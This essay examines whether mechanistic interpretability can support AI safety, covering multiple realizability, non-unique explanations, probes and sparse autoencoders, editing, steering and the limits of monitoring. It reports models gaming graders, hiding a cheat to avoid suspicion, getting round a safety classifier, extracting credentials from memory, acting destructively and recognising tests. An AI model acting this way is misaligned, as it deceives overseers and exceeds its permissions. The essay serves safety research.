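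The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, measured from the centre of the circle. The numbers 6 and 7 give the same answer, but their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the line through the centre and these two midpoints, so the network only has to identify the line. Doubling either angle gives 30° again, and a network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

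For each circle, the logit of a candidate answer *c* is

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. On the 12-hour clock, it is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7, which are exactly opposite each other. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, so the networks use several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

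The final answers don't distinguish the algorithms, but two measurements do. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two numbers' embeddings. Pizza starts by averaging the embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. Clock multiplies parts of one embedding by parts of the other, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% in the Pizza network, whose attention was fixed, and 33.36% in the Clock network, a standard transformer. Distance irrelevance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

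So even a complete test of a network's answers may not reveal its mechanism. But computing distance irrelevance requires only the logits, and someone without access to the network's internals might have noticed the difference by seeing how confident it was. Whether two networks behave alike therefore depends partly on whether their logits count as behaviour.

Later researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two ways of carrying out one abstract procedure. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined Zhong and colleagues' own models and found that groups of neurons in the Clock network formed the same flat disc as those in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks,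 the two architectures were almost indistinguishable on the measures they used. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Another architecture, which receives the two embeddings side by side, formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The standard example of multiple realizability in neural networks is therefore contested, and whether the networks use different algorithms depends on how much detail one includes in an algorithm. The networks' gradients still differ, whether or not their algorithms count as the same.

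### The argument from philosophy of mind

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus presumably feels pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about the sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, paper or entries in a ledger, which have no interesting physical properties in common. If Fodor is right, economists can explain inflation without physics, and psychologists don't have to wait for neuroscience.

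Applied to AI, this counts against the "only if" half of the claim that we understand an outcome if and only if we understand the inner structure. For example, many models might lie more when they expect nobody to check, even if the mechanism differs in each.

The usual reply, which Jaegwon Kim and others developed, is that each realization can still have its own mechanistic explanation. Biologists can study human pain and octopus pain separately. Zhong and colleagues likewise gave a detailed account of each of their two networks. Mechanistic explanation then remains possible, but researchers may have to repeat their work for every realization, and they would have to test whether a finding carries over to another model.

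One network may also contain several realizations. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran multiple imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and they think some combine Clock and Pizza. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers put the numbers on circles, and the researchers left the others mostly unexplained. A team that finds one mechanism for deception in a model can't assume it is the only one.

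### How many explanations fit one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could in principle determine a unique value for each parameter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation meeting a fixed standard. They trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search for explanations.

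Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can build it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", and in many other ways. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers tried two strategies:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 readings each, which makes about 45,500 explanations.
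- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as the algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings between them.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Among networks trained on a single logic gate, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The median number of algorithm-first explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

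The circuit-first counts probably overstate the problem. The circuit-first test checks only whether part of the network can do the task alone, so if two parallel routes both compute XOR, a circuit containing either one will pass. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small is designed to catch such omissions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that when two routes are each sufficient, adding interventions on single components makes the explanation unique again. But the algorithm-first search already used interventions, and 159 mappings still had perfect scores.

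XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has far more inputs, but also far more places where someone could locate an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but they think anyone who claims the results don't apply has to show why.

Researchers can't list every explanation of a large model, but they can check whether a method keeps finding the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the usual methods often do not. Estimates of a component's importance varied greatly between inputs from the same distribution, faster approximations increased that variance, and the resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of variation. Some of this instability could be ordinary noise, which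 larger samples would reduce, but they would not help if several circuits are equally good.

### What a flexible enough map can find

Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations before swapping some of them. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible map and proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task then perfectly fits any network that solves that task.

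The most important condition is that no layer loses information about the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to produce that output. The other conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer can lead to every output, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and that the network solves the task.

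The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train some. They used the Mary-and-John task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and proposed an algorithm that first detects whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights, so the map itself had produced the match. Non-linear maps could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In a different task, which compares pairs of vectors, the most complex map scored over 80% on a random network.

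These scores came from held-out test data, so checking a map on pairs that the search did not see is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The maps did fail a harder test, with low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An algorithm that began by copying the first vector was also hard to fit. It stayed at around 50% with every map, though the researchers suspect that a more powerful map would have succeeded.

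Linear maps were more informative. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's, which suggests that even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

Linear methods can mislead in another way. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a direction in activation space can activate the kind of hidden pathway described earlier. Suppose three neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The network outputs *x*, and only the third neuron contributes to it. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If a researcher replaces the first input's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the second input's, the activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

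This is what she would expect if that direction stored *x*. But the first neuron has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The third neuron, which the patch did not change, alone determines the output on those inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most people would find satisfactory. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu's team also argued that such explanations still help people predict and manipulate a model. That is a good defence of using the explanations to steer a model, but not of using them to learn what it does when nobody intervenes.

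### A processor whose mechanism was already known

These disputes are hard to judge when nobody knows the true mechanism. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this difficulty in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two.

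No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, although a neuroscientist might conclude that she had found the *Donkey Kong* transistors. Each transistor does a small, general job that one game may need and another may not. Other methods also found real patterns, including signs of the chip's clock signal, but did not recover the organisation an engineer would describe, with its registers, adder and instructions.

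The study shows that a repeatable causal effect can fall far short of a mechanistic explanation. It is not an argument against mechanistic explanation itself, because the chip has a mechanism and engineers understand it. Disabling single transistors is a crude experiment by today's standards. In an interchange intervention, a researcher would have to say what the adder computes and predict what happens when she swaps its contents. But she would first have to think of looking for an adder and guess which transistors belong to it.

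### Ways to choose between explanations

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the maps that succeeded on random networks, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which is often what researchers want to find out. Some features seem not to be linear. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linearity, but they say they can't formally justify this.

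Others prefer the simplest explanation. They have to assume that simple explanations are more likely to be true and that people can agree on what simplicity is. In the XOR experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different candidate.

In a separate 2025 paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of many explanatory virtues. They draw on Bayesian philosophy of science, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and the idea that good explanations appeal to general laws. The virtues include being accurate, unifying different observations and being hard to vary, meaning that changing the details would spoil the explanation. Most readings of the XOR network would do badly on this last virtue, since another reading of the same circuit often works just as well. But virtues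 can conflict, and it isn't obvious that a more virtuous explanation is more likely to be true.

Researchers can also test the methods on networks with known mechanisms. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns short programs into transformer weights, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the program. They then have to assume that the method will work equally well on networks that nobody designed. Random networks are a useful control, because if a method finds a sophisticated algorithm in one, the algorithm is probably an artifact of the method.

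Testing explanations on new inputs exposed the maps that relied on familiar names, but the researcher has to know which kinds of new input matter. According to *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ablation and patching support claims about how those edits affect a chosen measure, usually averaged over a chosen set of prompts. Claiming that an internal variable plays the same role elsewhere requires further assumptions. To specify those assumptions, the paper draws on causal representation learning, which studies when hidden variables can be recovered from data. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

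*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction, as formally defined, either holds or doesn't, even though explanations vary in quality and completeness. Ranking imperfect explanations therefore requires a graded measure.

### Whether safety needs a unique explanation

Physicists can describe the same system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to ask whether a unique explanation is achievable. A safety team could likewise accept any explanation that helps it predict and control a model.

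In *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the statistician Tyler McCormick calls a question identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. Such a question can be answered even if several explanations remain. McCormick is writing about scientists who infer mechanisms from data, but the criterion is also useful for studying the insides of networks.

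As rival explanations of one network, Clock and Pizza agree on what it will answer to 10 + 3 but disagree on which sums will go wrong when someone adds noise to the embeddings. Pizza predicts errors on pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while Clock gives no reason to expect errors there. Someone who had checked all 3,481 answers, but only without noise, wouldn't know which prediction to trust.

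How far a safety team needs to narrow down the explanations therefore depends on what it plans to do. A good predictor is enough to flag deceptive answers in conditions like those the team has tested. To remove a dangerous ability by deleting components, the team has to know where the mechanism is. To vouch for a model in conditions nobody can test, it needs the surviving explanations to agree about those conditions too. If they disagree, the team may choose one that passes every test but fails when conditions change. That failure would look like fragility, even though the explanation was wrong from the start. The team can reduce this risk by keeping several passing explanations and searching for inputs on which they disagree, because testing the model on those inputs will rule some of them out.

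## Whether known structure predicts safety-relevant behaviour

Premise 3, reliability of extrapolation, is that knowing a system's structural properties lets us make reliable claims about whether it is safe. How plausible this is depends on the kind of claim. A safety team might use its knowledge of a model's internals to detect deception, change the model so that it deceives people less, or assure others that the model won't deceive them at all.

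| Use | Example of a claim | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | This answer is deceptive | The signal also appears in honest answers, or some deceptive answers lack it |
| Change | Suppressing this component will reduce deception | Another component takes over, or the suppressed one also did something useful |
| Assurance | Nothing in this model will make it deceive users | The team missed one mechanism |

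Showing that a model is safe requires the most knowledge of its mechanisms. Suppose a model has three separate mechanisms for deception, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The search has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of finding at least one, which is enough to prove that the model can deceive. It has only a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding all three, and the team doesn't know that there are three to find. Multiple realizability, where different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, therefore makes it easier to show that a danger is present and harder to show that it is absent.

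### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and reasoned that if the learned features matched the concepts a model uses, a detector built on a few of them should work well on unfamiliar inputs. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

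An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

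Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discards information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. So information whose loss barely affects the score on an ordinary test can matter much more when the inputs change.

The autoencoder did help the team debug its data. The researchers looked at which features separated the two kinds of training prompt and noticed that only the harmless ones included questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods, both for detection and for finding such flaws. Two of the paper's five authors also worked on the DeepMind project, so it isn't a fully independent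 check.

DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed about what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not produce better detectors, so the experiment didn't test the quality of the decomposition. He also thought that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, and that its success should lower expectations of interpretability in general rather than of autoencoders in particular. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind project, replied that this result was only one of several disappointments that changed his mind.

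The probe's success matters as much for premise 3 as the autoencoder's failure does. A direction learnt from one set of jailbreaks also worked on another, which is a modest case of reliable extrapolation from a model's internals. Farr counts probes as part of the paradigm, so by his definition the experiment includes a success for the paradigm.

### Monitoring Claude during training

Anthropic has since used sparse autoencoder features to look for misbehaviour in models it was preparing to release. According to the 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers chose features linked to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, sampled transcripts from training, and flagged those where a feature was more active than in about 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for harmless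 reasons, such as the model writing a story about a deceitful character. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes internal features that were active during misconduct by the model. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another case, the model accidentally found the answer to its task in a database and submitted it with a deliberately widened margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written out its reasons for widening the margin, so someone reading its reasoning could have caught it. The features were more informative in other episodes, where concealment features were active even though the model's outputs and written reasoning were ambiguous.

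A feature's label can still suggest more than its activity proves. In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame" feature was active even though this was a valid solution. In another case, the model tried to get around a safety classifier that had blocked it. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but a second interpretability method, which turns activations into text, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention but not a belief that it was wrong.

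In June 2026, Anthropic likewise reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability evidence indicates the model is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Such findings support premise 3 for detection, but reviewing flagged transcripts can't show how many bad ones the method missed, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

### Locating a fact and changing it

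*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a seemingly sensible way to change a model's behaviour, which is to find the component responsible and alter it. The paper studied factual knowledge in GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. It used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the altered prompt is the original with noise added to the subject's name. In one example, adding noise to "Space Needle" reduces the probability of "Seattle" as its city from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect of a few neighbouring layers is the share of this drop that is reversed when their original activations are restored.

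Hase and colleagues then tried to overwrite 652 facts with false ones using ROME, a method that edits the weights of a single MLP layer. If tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

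The average edit at layer 6 scored 99%, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when they added noise to the input, which made the editing task resemble the tracing experiment.

The tracing results may still have been correct. They concern where information about a fact passes through the network, whereas editing requires knowing where best to override it. A fact that passes through one layer might also be overridden at an earlier or later one. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

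In intervention notation, tracing estimates *P*(*Y* | do(*h* = *h*\*)), where *h*\* is the clean activation and the input is noisy. Editing depends on *P*(*Y* | do(*W* = *W′*)), where *W′* is the new weight matrix and the input is ordinary. Someone can know the first probability exactly and still be wrong about the second. A full mechanistic explanation would connect the two by describing what the rest of the network does in each case, which a map of where activations matter leaves out. The experiment therefore counts against using localization to guide editing, at least for simple facts in the two older models tested, but it doesn't show that a fuller explanation would be equally useless.

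### Steering Claude Mythos Preview

A correct finding about one intervention can also mislead someone who applies the same intervention more strongly or in the opposite direction. Anthropic studied a transcript in which an early version of Mythos Preview had to push a signed change to some software but lacked the credentials. After the user objected that it had done this before, the model tried to extract credentials from a running process's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

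Suppressing this feature reduced the search for credentials, as one might expect, and the model attempted the task by ordinary means. But amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so a little more activity makes the action more salient, while a lot more activates whatever makes the model refuse.

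This makes it dangerous to infer a remedy from a feature's name. A developer who saw the feature active during misconduct might delete it, but Anthropic also reports that such features inhibit misconduct in some contexts, where deleting them could remove a restraint. Developers have to measure an intervention's effect in the conditions where they plan to use it.

Other steering results were surprising but more encouraging for premise 3. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In the unsteered model, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity in the positive emotional directions and lower activity in the negative ones. Because the correlation and the intervention agree, together they are better evidence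 than either would be alone.

Anthropic also suppressed directions linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. In automated behavioural tests, white-box methods or the model's own words indicated this recognition in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of those turns the model didn't mention it. In transcripts from Anthropic's internal use, the figure was about 0.3%. A probe for this recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool that turns activations into text.

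Suppressing these directions led to modest increases in misbehaviour, mainly in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The model's good behaviour may mostly not have depended on recognising tests, or the intervention may have removed only part of that recognition. The researchers couldn't steer more strongly, because they were already at roughly the greatest strength that kept the outputs coherent. They also compared the results with steering in random directions, which makes it less likely that the increases came from disturbing the network in general.

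Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learnt to predict text. This finding is the most relevant to fragility because it means a correct account of what a feature did could become wrong after more training, even if the feature was just as active. The changed effects also made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how active particular features were. In some cases, the researchers learnt more by searching the training data for phrases or commands associated with the behaviour.

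### Showing that a danger is absent

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks". To show that no jailbreaks remained, developers would need to search every mechanism by which one could succeed.

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that the initial probability of a hidden objective is *p*, that a search would find it with probability *s*, and that there are no false alarms. Then

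*P*(hidden objective | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 10% and *s* is 80%, an unsuccessful search reduces the probability to 2.2%. If *s* is 8%, the probability falls only to 9.3%.

Researchers rarely know *s* for a real model, but they can estimate it in cases where they already know the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. This shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well while missing most of the features. However, artificial data may be a poor guide to language models, and missing a feature isn't the same as missing an objective.

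Another approach is to plant a secret in a model and ask people to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Marks later said that semantic search, which looks through training data by meaning, was a good baseline. He took this mainly as a sign that people need interpretability less often than he had thought. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* worried that such studies had made behavioural methods look too powerful. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model seem friendly, so its outputs might hide more and its internals might reveal comparatively more. A planted secret can therefore make either interpretability or behavioural methods look better than they would against a secret that arose in ordinary training.

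*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) gives the best-known argument that coverage will remain inadequate. Nanda used to accept the usual case for interpretability, that a deceptive AI could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes. He now objects that this case holds behavioural methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers have no list of a model's true features to check them against. It is also unclear when researchers could stop looking for deception, since even someone who understood 99% of a model might have missed the part that mattered.

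One commenter replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. The developer would then accept worse performance instead of running parts nobody understood. But another commenter wrote that existing explanations account for no more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. A deeper objection was that the supposedly understood part might still contain things nobody understood, for example in the exact values of the activations. Leaving out the unexplained part could also reduce performance substantially, as it did in the GPT-4 autoencoder test.

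Nanda's conclusion is more limited than his title might suggest. He thinks behavioural methods won't reliably find deception in a superintelligent system either, and he still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods because its errors may differ from theirs. He also says he has low confidence in his forecast, partly because future AI systems might do much of the research. His argument supports incompleteness more directly than fragility, because even a network whose structure never changed could contain a mechanism that nobody had found.

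A related criticism is that any explanation short enough to understand has to leave out unusual cases. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this makes such explanations much less useful for safety, because risks often arise in those cases. The GPT-2 small circuit, for example, failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, as representation engineering does. That may give developers better ways to change a model, but anyone using it as evidence that a model is safe would still have to show that it captured the unusual cases.

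Mechanistic knowledge does support a guarantee in some small systems. *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* reports proofs of minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. But a proof that a model is right at least 99% of the time doesn't show what it does in the remaining cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the main problem with proofs is that they have to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of the network, including interactions with no bearing on the behaviour, and each allowance weakens the guarantee.

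A developer could settle for an estimate instead of a proof. If a model produces a dangerous output once in a million prompts, testing it on 10,000 random prompts gives only about a 1% chance of seeing one. A talk on *Low probability estimation* describes methods that use a model's internals to estimate how likely such outputs are, and that do better than random sampling. These methods extrapolate from known structure to behaviour that nobody has observed, which is the kind of extrapolation premise 3 requires.

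Companies' own safety reports also give reasons for caution. In its assessment of the risks from Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

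### From particular failures to the whole paradigm

Farr and his co-authors base their wider conclusion on self-repair and on a 2024 finding by Luke Bailey and colleagues that very different activations can accompany the same harmful behaviour. They see both as signs of "broader limits" to what the causal-mechanistic paradigm can do for safety, not just as technical problems that better monitoring would solve.

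The evidence currently supports this conclusion for assurance. Variety in a model's internals makes it harder to know that a search has covered everything, and nobody has shown adequate coverage of a large model. The conclusion is too broad for detection, because a monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases. Anthropic's reviewers found misconduct without understanding all of Mythos Preview, and their findings would still be useful if they had missed other misconduct.

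The failures of several methods would count against the whole paradigm if they had a common cause that would also affect better methods. The failures here seem to have different causes. DeepMind's autoencoder lost information that a linear probe could use, causal tracing didn't measure what someone editing the model needed to know, and the risky-code feature in Mythos Preview apparently had two roles. A better explanation could in principle deal with each. Farr and his co-authors could reply by predicting that researchers will always find another exception, but two or three failures are weak evidence for that prediction.

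The changes during post-training are better evidence for their view because they affect what a known feature does, not just whether researchers have found it. But Anthropic doesn't report what share of features changed in this way or by how much. Researchers could find out by steering each feature at one stage of training, recording the effect, predicting the effect at a later stage, and then steering it again. They could also learn whether the features that keep their effects have something in common. If so, a safety team could build its monitors on those features.

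## Whether the methods keep up with larger models

Features that keep their effects would help a safety team only if researchers could find them in models as large as commercial ones. Many critics say they can't, because interpretability does not scale. This objection is separate from the fragility argument, since a network's structure could stay the same for decades and still be too big for anyone to explain. Researchers in the field have long had the same worry. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) named scalability as a challenge his team still had to address.

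### Four meanings of "does not scale"

The weakest version of the scaling objection, which critics sometimes make, is that the experiments need too much computing power. Patching components one at a time is slow, but the gradient approximation described earlier estimates the effects of patching all of them in a single backward pass, and researchers can calculate every component's direct effect from one ordinary run. The computation these estimates need therefore grows roughly in line with the computation needed to run the model.

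Human labour is a bigger problem. The autoencoder that researchers trained on GPT-4 had 16 million features. At one minute per feature and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 133 years to name them all, and would still not know how the features affect one another.

Other critics argue that the explanations leave out too much of what a model does. The older online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* already includes the complaint that then-current work "fails to explain much of the performance of models". More staff and computing power would help only if the methods can find what is missing.

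The most radical claim is that there is no explanation short enough for a person to understand. If that is true, faster computers and automated researchers could produce a longer explanation, but nobody could follow it.

### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a well-known argument for the radical claim. Their argument can be reduced to the following premises.

1. Complex systems have countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components, and they have properties that a few of those components would not have. Scientists therefore study them at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere.
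2. Large AI models are complex systems, and the complexity that makes them powerful also makes them opaque.
3. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, ideally using only short-term memory.
4. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and nobody is likely to fit its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, engineers could probably replace the model with one that was orders of magnitude more efficient.

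They conclude that people should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and assume it will not succeed. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

The first premise is a reason to describe a system at a higher level, but a higher-level description can still be mechanistic. Weather models calculate how pressure, heat and moisture in one region of air affect the next. They leave out individual molecules, but they still describe parts and their causal effects. Interpretability researchers can likewise choose components larger than neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. The self-repair experiments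 support this, but they also show which later layers take over, which is a partial mechanistic account of that organisation.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to a similar argument, that faithful explanations become useless because they have to grow with the system. He says that biologists are undaunted by living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Being able to record everything inside a network and repeat any experiment is a real advantage, but people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, not the weights.

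Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that interpretability has attracted talent and millions of dollars over a decade and a half with "roughly nonexistent" returns. One of their examples is a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until the researchers tried a different dataset. Another is saliency maps, which in one test barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. That is a serious failure, but it is little evidence about the study of circuits, because Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps.

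Potts thinks the general charge is unfair because, for instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. But he agreed in August 2025 that he had no success story in safety to point to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, described earlier, came after that date and may count as one.

### Explaining one behaviour at a time

Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that nobody will write a paragraph that explains everything a large model does. The weights can take up a terabyte, and a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, which is a billion times less. But researchers mostly explain single behaviours, such as how a model chooses a closing quotation mark, and such an explanation can leave out nearly all of the weights.

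An explanation can also be short because it describes something without replacing it. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities by looking them up in a stored list. Saying so is informative, but the sentence doesn't contain the list, so nobody could run it instead of the model. A short explanation therefore doesn't imply that the model is needlessly large. The short-term memory requirement is too strict as well. An engineer can't keep the whole design of an airliner in her head, but she can look up what a particular valve does in the documentation.

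The argument is much stronger against assurance. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that even someone with plenty of time and only one specific question about a model would have to deal with the detail of the whole model to answer it perfectly. She would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates her answer. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether every small region of inputs could have its own mechanistic explanation even if no single explanation covered them all. One way to find out would be to merge explanations from many prompts and test the result, as suggested earlier.

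### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) as evidence that the methods might not scale, but its results are more mixed. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied activation patching and related tools to a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, where it has to work out the right answer and then give its letter. When scored on the letter, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model got 26%, about the same as guessing, while the larger model got 68%, so researchers could study this skill only in the larger one.

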